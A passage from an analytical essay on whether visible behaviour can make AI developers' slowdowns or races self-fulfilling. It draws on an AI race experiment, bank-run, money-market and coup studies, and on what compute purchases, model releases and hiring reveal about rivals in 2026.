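Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, come closer to that second kind of game. They recruited 471 people online through Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

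The company that had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie the two companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. After each round, both participants saw what the other had chosen and how far each company had moved.

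The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. In a 10% treatment that the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because 69% of those participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

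The size of the prize may explain why risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize, and its expected payoff rises to about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60% and about 99 when it is 90%.

Participants' choices depended more on what had happened earlier in the race. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe choice, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 70%. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also had odds of choosing it in later rounds that were about a third higher, though this effect was weaker and only marginally significant once the regression included recent moves. Fernández Domingos and Han stress that these analyses were exploratory and not preregistered,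 and that the findings are associations, not proof of cause.

The preregistered regression is a further reason for caution, because the opponent's influence is smaller when the model allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. For a participant who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the similar exploratory regression, and the effect narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs evidently played Unsafe much more than others, perhaps because partners copied each other early on or because some pairs contained bolder people.

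The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has even weaker support. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect is significant (p = 0.048) only when the regression also includes the participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

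First choices also persist outside races. Belotti, Campioni and colleagues (2021) found in *Born to Run* that participants in a repeated bank-run game mainly followed the outcome of the previous round and their own initial choice. Participants faced different people during the game, so a history shared with one partner cannot explain this persistence.

In Cheung and Friedman's experiment, players followed one another into an action that paid only if enough others joined. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, players seem to have followed one another into the action that paid more in each round whatever the rival did. Visible behaviour can therefore spread racing as well as slowing down, depending on the payoffs. But every participant in the AI race experiment could see the rival's choices, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding those choices would have made people play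 more safely.

### From students to AI companies

Participants typically earned about €14 to €22 in Heinemann and colleagues' sessions and $21 in Cheung and Friedman's, while the bonus in the AI race experiment was at most £5. Researchers cannot infer from such small payments how much revenue a company would give up for a joint slowdown. The direction of participants' responses is more likely to apply to companies. Participants took the joint risk less often when the safe option paid more, and more often when success was close, and neither response obviously depends on small stakes.

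Executives may also reason differently from students. An AI company can employ people to study its rivals and work out what they expect of one another, so it may get beyond three layers of beliefs. That would bring it closer to common knowledge, where theory allows several equilibria, and the small effect of common information on students would then be a poor guide to how companies behave. But a company's board, investors and staff may disagree, which could make its moves harder to predict than one person's.

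Laboratory players can also see each other's actions more clearly than AI developers can. In Cheung and Friedman's game, the monitoring lag was half a second, an attack was easy to recognize, and a player could reverse it with one click. A developer that notices a rival's late model release has to guess whether the rival slowed down on purpose or ran into technical trouble. The experiments can show how people respond to visible behaviour, but not whether AI developers' behaviour is visible enough to provoke the same response.

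Practice also matters. In the first round of Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, about 11 of the 15 participants in a session made choices consistent with a sensible threshold, compared with at least 13 in the last four rounds. Cheung and Friedman excluded the first periods of each session from their analysis because a few players seemed confused. Developers attempting their first joint slowdown would be similarly inexperienced, and they would not have dozens of further rounds in which to learn.

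In the AI race experiment, only the winner faced the danger, whereas a serious AI accident could harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing transparency, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in later versions. A direct test of visibility would have both companies share the danger and vary only whether each could see the other's choices.

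## Bank runs and other crises in which people watched each other

Angeletos and Werning open their 2006 paper with Argentina's crisis of 2001–02, when the government devalued the peso, defaulted on its debt and suspended bank payments. The forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits had deteriorated steadily throughout 2001. News media and investor reports covered both, and people making economic decisions watched them closely. Every saver who withdrew money changed the figures that other savers were reading.

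These figures were an endogenous public signal, but Argentina's economy was also getting worse, and a single national crisis has no comparison group. Economists have therefore looked for runs with many depositors, funds or banks, in which some people could see others withdraw and some could not.

### Telling copying from shared news

A depositor may withdraw money after a neighbour does because they saw the neighbour in the queue and joined it. But both may instead have heard the same bad news, or the bank may really be getting weaker. Copying and shared news both depend on what depositors know, whereas a weakening bank can lose depositors one after another even if none of them knows what the others are doing.

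Proof that people copied one another would not show that another outcome was possible, because players in Dasgupta's and Qi's models learn from one another's moves and the game can still have only one threshold equilibrium. To show that, a field study would need the evidence the laboratory tests looked for, either different outcomes in the same circumstances or an irrelevant event that changed the outcome, like Shurchkov's uninformative announcements.

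Iyer and Puri (2012), in *Understanding Bank Runs*, studied a run that was unlikely to have been caused by a decline in the bank's condition. In March 2001 the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat failed after lending recklessly to stockbrokers. Depositors then ran on a smaller cooperative bank in the same city. Its exposure to the failed bank was 0.001% of its assets, it had no exposure to the stock market, and the press did not report on it. The run ended within days without central bank intervention.

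The bank's records show the time of each withdrawal to the minute. Of 10,691 people with transaction accounts, 307 withdrew more than three quarters of their balance in three days. Indian banks ask new customers for an introduction from an existing customer. Iyer and Puri used these introductions to work out who knew whom, since customers with the same introducer probably have a common acquaintance. They also grouped depositors by neighbourhood.

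Depositors were more likely to withdraw when more of their group had already done so. Iyer and Puri estimate that contact with someone who had run gave a depositor a 3.6% chance of running as a result if the two were in the same introducer group, and a 6% chance if they were in the same neighbourhood. They compare these figures with a 2.8% chance of running for a depositor with no runners in their network. The comparison is rough because the 2.8% covers the whole bank run, while the other figures describe a single contact.

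Acquaintances also tend to resemble one another and to hear the same rumours. Iyer and Puri surveyed 282 depositors and found that the effect of introducer groups remained strong after they controlled for age, wealth and education, while the neighbourhood effect fell just short of statistical significance. When members of the same introducer group ran, they stood next to each other in the queue in about 35% of cases, compared with the roughly 6% expected if they had arrived at random. Social contact clearly mattered, but the evidence that friends copied one another is weaker, because those who went to the bank together may have heard the same rumour.

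Whatever its cause, the contagion was too weak to sustain itself, and about 97% of transaction customers kept most of their money in the bank. Long-standing customers, and those whose households had borrowed from the bank, were less likely to run even when others in their group were running.

### Fear of being left behind

A depositor who sees others withdraw their money may do the same because the withdrawals suggest that the bank is weak, or because the depositor knows the bank is sound but fears that the others will drain its cash. The toy game depends only on the second kind of motive.

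Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers (2014), in *Runs on Money Market Funds*, tried to separate the two motives. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and investors expect to redeem their shares for $1 each at any time. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a fund that held about $750 million of Lehman's debt disclosed that its shares were worth less than $1. Institutional investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from funds of the same type that week, although many of these funds held little or no Lehman debt.

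Many funds sell the same portfolio to several groups of customers, and only those who invest very large sums get the lowest fees. Because all the groups own the same assets, differences in asset quality cannot explain differences in their behaviour. The largest investors left fastest. Groups with annual fees below 0.15% withdrew about 35 percentage points more of their assets than groups with fees above 0.45%.

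Smaller institutions knew less about the portfolios, so their withdrawals revealed little about asset quality. They could still drain a fund's cash if they owned much of the fund. Between 10 and 16 September, if smaller institutions owned nearly all of a fund, a 1% withdrawal by them led its large investors to withdraw about 0.8% the next day. If they owned very little of it, the large investors hardly reacted. Fear of being left behind explains this pattern more readily than shared news does.

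The later results fit this account less well. At the peak of the run, from 17 to 19 September, large investors responded to smaller ones only within the same day, which makes it hard to tell who followed whom. After 19 September, large investors again responded to smaller investors' withdrawals from the previous day, almost one for one in funds that smaller investors dominated. By then the US Treasury had offered to guarantee the funds, which should have reduced the fear.

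Large investors also followed one another. At the peak, a 1% withdrawal by these investors preceded a further 0.29% the next day. If each round triggered the next at this rate, the original 1% would lead to only about 0.4% more in total. Reactions within a day would add to this, so we can't tell from daily figures whether withdrawals could grow without limit.

On 17 September a tenth of the funds lost more than 15% of their assets, while the median fund lost about 2%. Even funds with comparatively safe portfolios had a significant chance of losing 25% in a day. If there were multiple equilibria, some sound funds could suffer runs while others escaped. But Schmidt and colleagues note that a single, fragile equilibrium, in which small differences have large effects, could produce the same pattern. The published version, *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (2016), concludes that the flows are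 consistent with a simple model of coordination under incomplete information.

### Reaching more people with the same signal

*The Radio and Bank Distress in the Great Depression* (Ziebarth, 2016) directly tests Angeletos and Werning's model of early and late movers. Households without a radio represent the early movers, and households with one represent the late movers, who hear how many others have withdrawn. Under the model, bad news should lead to more withdrawals where more people hear it.

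In US counties where radio ownership was 10 percentage points higher in the 1930 census, deposits fell by 4.3 points more between 1930 and 1933, or by 2.4 points more in the lowest of the main estimates. Ziebarth calculates that without radios, the average fall in deposits would have been between one eleventh and one sixth smaller.

Counties with many radios may have differed in other ways, so Ziebarth controls for unemployment, wages and farm values. He also uses differences in radio ownership that come from how well the ground conducted radio signals, which should not depend on the health of the banks. The estimated effect is then larger. With the preferred method, Ziebarth finds little relationship between deposits in the calmer years from 1920 to 1923 and later radio ownership. The effect was smaller in urban counties, where newspapers already spread news quickly.

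This supports the direction of the theory, but the mechanism is less certain. Radios carried news about the economy and failed banks as well as about what other depositors were doing. In Ziebarth's calculations with the model, going from almost no radios to almost universal ownership changes the probability of a run by only a few percentage points, and other parameter values do not make the predicted effect much larger.

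A more recent case involved social media. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023 (Axios, *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds*, 2023). *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) measured how exposed each listed bank was to Twitter before the run, so that tweets about the collapse would not affect the measure. The first version of the study drew on about 5.4 million tweets (Fortune, 2023).

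During the run, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than others. In a June 2023 version, Cookson and colleagues had put the gap at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks. Exposure also predicted larger deposit outflows at banks with the usual weaknesses. Within the run, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further share price losses, especially when users retweeted posts widely. Negative sentiment did not amplify the risk.

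The effect of attention suggests that people cared how many others were reading the tweets, as they would with a public signal. If the tweets had mattered only as news about the banks, one would expect their tone to matter. But an event that worried investors could have caused both the tweets and the falling share prices, and the hourly results cover investors' trades, not depositors' withdrawals. In a presentation of the study, Cookson and colleagues describe a run as the bad one of two equilibria, which is the theory behind their work and which their estimates do not test.

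### Whether another outcome was possible

Some historical bank runs had triggers similar to Shurchkov's uninformative announcements. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. According to the newspapers, 53 of the runs on national banks began with misinformation or confusion unrelated to the bank or the economy. Only 11% of those 53 runs ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

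Across all runs, failure also depended heavily on the bank's condition. Banks in the weakest tenth failed in 59% of runs, while those in the strongest tenth seldom failed. Runs that followed runs on other local banks were less likely to end in failure, which suggests that news of other runs often alarmed the customers of healthy banks. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that runs before deposit insurance mainly triggered the failure of banks that were already insolvent. It adds that depositors have less reason to join a run when others are inattentive.

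Correia and colleagues argue that their results temper the view that small shocks can tip a banking system into a bad equilibrium. The results are strong evidence that panic alone rarely destroyed a sound bank, but they do not rule out that it could have done so if banks had lacked defences. Owners put in money, other banks lent, and in 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily closed its doors, often while examiners checked its books. Rumours could still start a run at a sound bank, so the start of a run may have been self-fulfilling even where its outcome was not.

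Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fit a global game to the history of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. There was at least one attempted coup in 839 of 10,764 country-years, and a coup succeeded in 376 of those. The model has the same structure as the toy game, with joining a coup in place of slowing and the strength of the regime as θ. Besides their private estimates, participants know the average strength of regimes in similar countries, and θ varies around this average with a spread that Baker and colleagues set to 1. This shared knowledge works like a published figure with σ_z = 1, so there is a single equilibrium if the private error σ_x is at most about 2.51.

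Estimating σ_x requires knowing how many people joined each coup, which the data do not include. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than 10% joined the coups labelled conspiracies and more than 90% joined those labelled popular. All 198 conspiracies failed, and 71 of the 82 popular coups succeeded. They estimate σ_x at about 1.0 when the model leaves out country characteristics and typically 1.75 when it includes them.

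Both estimates are below 2.51, but this does not show that coups had only one possible outcome, because Baker and colleagues assume a single equilibrium. Their method needs one predicted threshold for each set of circumstances, and they do not compare the model with one that allows several equilibria. The estimates depend on the participation cutoffs, and stricter ones (5% and 95%) generally make σ_x larger. The fit shows that a model with one equilibrium can describe coups, and the model gives a way to separate the motives for a coup from its chances of success.

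Nobody in this model sees anyone else act, although plotters and soldiers would surely try to find out who had joined. Suppose nearly all potential participants waited for a shared reading of how many early movers had joined. With this reading added to the model's existing public information, several equilibria are possible at either estimate of σ_x if the observation noise σ_ε is below about 0.8. Even a crude reading could be enough, since an error of 0.8 turns a true share of 50% into 21% or 79%. Coups could therefore have been self-fulfilling even if the estimates of σ_x are correct.

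### Depositors and AI developers

A depositor who runs is more like a developer that races than one that slows, even though slowing takes the place of attacking in the toy game. Both the depositor and the racing developer protect themselves at the expense of the group, and both have more reason to do so when others do. The money market evidence, in which investors withdrew because they feared the damage other people's withdrawals could do, therefore bears most directly on how a race might spread. A slowdown would need developers to hold back because they saw others holding back, and these studies mostly measure people rushing to protect themselves because others did.

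Depositors also far outnumber frontier AI developers. In Gujarat, the bank survived a run by 307 people, but with only a few developers, one firm's decision might be enough to start or stop a race.

Bank runs and similar crises also move faster than AI development. During the Gujarat run, someone withdrew about every three minutes, and the largest money fund outflows took place within a week. Depositors often had to choose before they could check a rumour. AI developers build data centres and train models over months or years, which gives them time to verify what a rival is doing and to negotiate. But the slower pace also makes it harder to reverse course.

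Deposit insurance, emergency lending and temporary closures can stop a bank run while examiners find out whether the bank is sound. AI developers have no established equivalent to protect a firm from falling behind while it waits to see whether its rivals have really slowed.

Researchers could compare thousands of depositors, hundreds of funds and nearly 4,000 runs, and they still struggled to tell whether people were copying each other or reacting to the same news. This is harder to tell for the AI pauses of 2026, which involve only a handful of developers in one industry.

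## What compute purchases, model releases and hiring reveal

Depositors in the run on the Gujarat bank could see who was standing in the queue, but AI developers cannot observe one another so directly. To judge whether a rival is racing or slowing, they can look at how much computing power it buys, which models it releases and whom it tries to hire. Any of these signals could give developers a shared estimate of how many of them are slowing, but only if it reaches rivals soon enough, is accurate enough, and depends more on the developer's pace than on other things, such as demand for its products.

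### Compute purchases

*Compute* is the computing power, from specialized chips in large data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. All five publish their capital spending every quarter, so rivals and investors see the same figures at the same time.

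These figures contain few surprises. In February 2026 Epoch AI forecast first-quarter spending of $155.1 billion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) later reported an actual total of $156.1 billion. Companies also announce their plans for the year. In July Google raised its 2026 plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a note by the investment manager GSFM. Quarterly reports therefore mostly confirm decisions that companies made months earlier, and revised plans contain more new information.

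Satellites can reveal the same decisions sooner. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that a large data centre takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify these sites in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They also read the permits builders file with local authorities. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat a building can shed, and from that its computing power. About 80% of these power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

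Public information about AI compute is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its public database includes about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and many governments elsewhere put no permits online. About 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, according to estimates from customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but rivals know much less about how Chinese developers use it. Some companies also have information that the public lacks, because the research firm SemiAnalysis sells them its satellite-based model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

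AI developers often use data centres owned by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and the terms for individual sites are often secret. Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists among the record-holders for the largest AI data centre, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic uses it. A rival that saw only the building would have attributed the compute to the wrong company.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses. It combines power disclosures, financial filings and data centre research. The table below gives the estimates in millions of H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column was calculated for this question. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If a developer with that split halved its research compute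 and left those chips idle, its total compute use would fall by a quarter.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% interval | After a cut of a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.19 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 0.89 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 0.75 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.46 |

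For every developer except SpaceXAI, the reduced figure still lies inside the interval, so an outsider with only these estimates could easily miss the cut. Part of the error probably stays the same from one estimate to the next, so a fall over time would be easier to spot than the table implies. But Epoch AI did not publish these December 2025 figures until September 2026.

A developer that slowed would also have little reason to leave chips idle. In Gan's models of the AI race, the same chips serve customers, research on stronger models and safety research, and the stock of chips keeps growing whatever the developer does. A developer can therefore slow down by moving chips from research to serving customers, without changing its purchases. In Gan's calibration, a developer that cuts the research share of its compute from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months to make the progress it would otherwise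 have made in 18. Safety work also needs chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Purchases mostly reflect customer demand. Google raised its spending plan as its cloud revenue rose 82% over the year and its backlog of orders nearly quadrupled. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei attributed Anthropic's need for more computing power to its rapid growth. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest buyers would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 and still fall short of demand. Most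 AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. With demand this strong, purchases would grow for a while even if every developer had decided to slow its research.

Decisions to build data centres are expensive to reverse. Epoch AI puts the cost of one gigawatt of computing equipment at about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. An owner that changes its plans can still rent out the capacity, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google, so the spending commits a company to owning compute but not to using it to race.

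### Model releases

Everyone learns of a release on the same day, and outsiders can test the model within hours. A release therefore gives them better evidence of what a rival can do than any purchase, but the evidence comes late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and outsiders can directly observe only the last stage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this delay as a fixed lag, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

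Developers sometimes shorten the lag before rivals learn of a new capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company had already warned that Astra might reach this level, and it was still describing the safeguards that a release would require. Rivals therefore knew about an important ability of the model before they could use it, but only because OpenAI chose to publish, and a developer that wanted to hide a lead would have kept quiet.

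In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for developers.

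Perplexity is close to an ideal public signal of capability, because every developer can calculate it from the early part of training, long before release. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, objected that it does not track a model's full range of abilities and that developers can game it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. He also thought it could push companies to work more on the later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture. Amodei welcomed the release, and Anthropic later shared information about its scores.

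Launch dates alone are weak evidence that developers react to one another, even though rivals' launches often seem to come close together. Some would do so by chance. If five developers each released one major model every 13 weeks, each picking the week at random, at least two would launch in the same week in about 58% of those 13-week periods. Shared causes would produce more clusters, since new chips reach several developers at about the same time. A study of release timing would have to allow for both, and would still need something like evidence that a company moved a planned date after hearing about a rival's launch.

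A company can withdraw a model, but its rivals will already have learned what is possible. Once a model exists, its developer can easily launch it earlier than planned. A launch therefore reveals more about decisions the company made months earlier, when it trained the model, than about how fast it intends to go next.

### Hiring

Anyone can see job advertisements on the day they appear. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings (*Leading AI companies*). Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the openings at several developers in early March 2026 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

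The job postings reveal much more about products than about the pace of research. From 15 openings at OpenAI, Denain and Hutcheson infer that the company is building a portable device with a camera. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, with 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research accounted for 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, so a rival that counted all openings would mostly be measuring how many customers the two companies hoped to win.

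The research openings are also hard to interpret. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that 20 openings could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet. Companies also need fewer people for the same research as AI takes over more of it, so a research department could speed up a great deal without posting new jobs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at list prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

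Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic was advertising for specialists to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models. The advertisements could be a sign that Anthropic was slowing down, since a slowdown would involve more safety work. But a company about to release a more dangerous model would need the same specialists.

Attempts to recruit a rival's researchers are probably more informative. The pay a company offers to get a researcher now indicates how much it values a few months, though a shortage of researchers also pushes up pay. The researchers' employer learns about private offers from them, while other developers hear differing rumours. In Qi's model, private observations like these leave only one threshold equilibrium.

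Hiring is the easiest of these actions to reverse. A company can withdraw a job advertisement overnight at almost no cost, so rivals have little reason to treat it as a commitment. Dismissing people costs more, but outsiders may not notice for weeks.

### Evidence that developers react

Visible actions can make racing or slowing self-fulfilling only if developers change course in response to them. The growth in compute is weak evidence that they do. All the large buyers are spending more at the same time, but they face the same surge in demand, so they may not be reacting to each other. Iyer and Puri had the same problem in their study of bank runs, because friends who both withdrew their money may have heard the same rumour. Demand and rivalry are also hard to separate, because a developer that runs out of chips loses customers to competitors that have them.

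Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened as the company spent heavily on compute, while Anthropic had been more disciplined in its spending. If investors punish the biggest spender for its visible purchases, that company and its rivals could decide to spend less.

Safety policies are better evidence, because a developer can use them to state in advance how it will respond to a rival. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide which safeguards a powerful model needs. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk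 of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the policy showed that competition governs the company's decisions.

The clause resembles the reply to a shared reading in the models above, since one developer's visible release changes another's best choice. OpenAI would have to acknowledge any adjustment, so a third developer could react to both the release and OpenAI's response. The conditions slow this process down. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, they also limit it, because two developers with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other. The clause permits an adjustment but does not require one, and a rival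 that held back would not trigger it. It could help spread weaker safeguards, but it gives no developer a reason to slow because others have.

The clause may not last, because Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in September 2026, OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 revision.

Anthropic shared perplexity scores within weeks of OpenAI doing so, a small example of one developer following another towards openness. This is only one case, and the two companies had already agreed that the industry needed shared measures. A company also gives up far less by disclosing scores than by slowing its research. Still, the case shows the kind of quick response from a rival that a visible slowdown would need.

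### Why slowing is harder to see

Racing produces visible signs that are hard to explain in any other way, such as land cleared for data centers and the release of stronger models. If a developer slows down, observers see only that these signs are missing, which could have many causes.

In January 2025, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch AI saw the halt in overhead images and concluded that the project would take longer than planned, but could not tell from the images why work had stopped. Chip sales are similarly hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with some signs of a further slowdown. The slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips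 by the quarter that ended in July.

Estimates of chip sales are rough. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure, and the estimates count delivered chips, some of which are not yet running. A jump in shipments can also be misleading. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped to Google between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because of a switch to a more powerful model. The number of chips rose by only about 65%.

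A missing release is just as ambiguous. Under the cited version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level of risk until it has sufficiently reduced the associated dangers. A model may be late because its safeguards are unfinished or because it performed worse than its developer hoped. The developer could also be using it internally to build the next model, in which case the lack of a release would hide that the developer is racing.

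Judging by release dates alone, rivals would need most of a year to become fairly confident that a developer had halved its pace. Suppose a racing developer releases a major model every three months on average and a slowing developer every six, at random times. Observers who initially thought racing and slowing equally likely would put the chance that a developer is slowing at 62% after three months without a release, 73% after six and 88% after a year. These figures ignore technical delays and secret internal work, which would make a gap in releases even less informative.

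This difference would help developers enforce an agreed slowdown but make it harder for one developer to start a slowdown by example. If developers had already agreed to slow down, visible launches and new data centres would help them catch a rival that broke the agreement, although they could still miss a secret advance made with existing chips. In Kyriazis and Lou's model, everyone sees the leader's move, but a developer that simply went a quarter without a launch would not prompt rivals to follow. It would have to announce that it was slowing down and let others check.

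### How much noise the theory tolerates

The model of a shared reading can help test whether signals this poor could still matter. Its condition for several equilibria was σ_ε²σ_x < 0.40, where σ_x is the private error and σ_ε is the observation noise. The table applies this condition to a range of private errors. The last column shows the reading for a true share of 50%, given the largest noise that still allows several equilibria and a chance error of typical size.

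| Private error σ_x | Largest noise σ_ε | Reading of a true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.2% or 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2% or 98% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 8% or 92% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 16% or 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 24% or 76% |

If developers typically misjudge the share needed for a slowdown by 20 percentage points, a joint slowdown and a joint race could both be equilibria even if everyone mistakes an industry in which half the developers are slowing for one in which 92% are.

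Nobody has measured either number for AI developers. The private error is especially hard to estimate because nobody has seen a joint slowdown succeed or fail, so the true share needed is unknown. The test only shows which combinations of the two numbers would allow self-fulfilling outcomes.

Chip sales alone may be too noisy even for this lenient test. Suppose slowing meant leaving half of the research chips idle, and leading developers bought all AI chips, which exaggerates their effect on total sales. Sales would then fall by a quarter if every developer slowed and by an eighth if half of them did. Epoch AI's intervals imply a typical error of about 28%. An error of that size would make an industry in which half the developers were slowing look as if all of them were racing or all of them were slowing. This is more noise than the condition allows at a private error of 0.1.

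Signals from compute, releases and hiring could together allow several equilibria even if each is too noisy to do so alone. Suppose each gives developers a reading with a noise of 3, so that a true 50% typically reads as 99.9% or 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the average of the three readings has a noise of about 1.7, which is low enough for several equilibria at a private error of 0.1 but not at 0.2. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because strong demand leads a company to buy more chips, advertise more sales jobs and launch more products. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the combined noise is about 2.4, which is too high for several equilibria at either private error.

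The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to exaggerate a slowdown as to hide it. If slowing is harder to see than racing, the reading will usually be too low. Developers who know this can correct for it, as they can with biased public statements. If nobody corrects for it, and the reading is typically 16% when 50% of developers are slowing, the effect in the earlier example (c = 0.5, σ_x = 0.1 and σ_ε = 1) is the same as raising the share needed by 0.1. Both outcomes are then possible when the share needed is between about 0.11 and 0.69, instead of between 0.21 and 0.79. Slowdowns that would need 70% to 79% of developers are no longer possible, and races become possible when the share needed is between about 0.11 and 0.21, where a slowdown used to be certain.

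The formula differs most from the industry in assuming many small players, while Epoch AI's study of compute use covers just five developers. With five, each developer's choice changes the share that slows by 20 percentage points and can decide whether a slowdown holds. Suppose a slowdown needs three of the five, and one developer is sure that two others have already slowed. If it slows as well, the slowdown holds, and it gains 1 − c whatever the remaining two do. It therefore needs reliable evidence about those two rivals, not a guess about what anyone else believes, and the public estimates of chips and the archives of job postings do not provide that evidence.

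## The calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

Rivals can learn little about a slowdown from a developer's chips, releases or job postings, but the developer can tell them that it is slowing. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training. These events are the closest thing to a field test of whether AI developers slow down when their rivals do, though they cover only a few companies over a few months.

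### Offers and petitions

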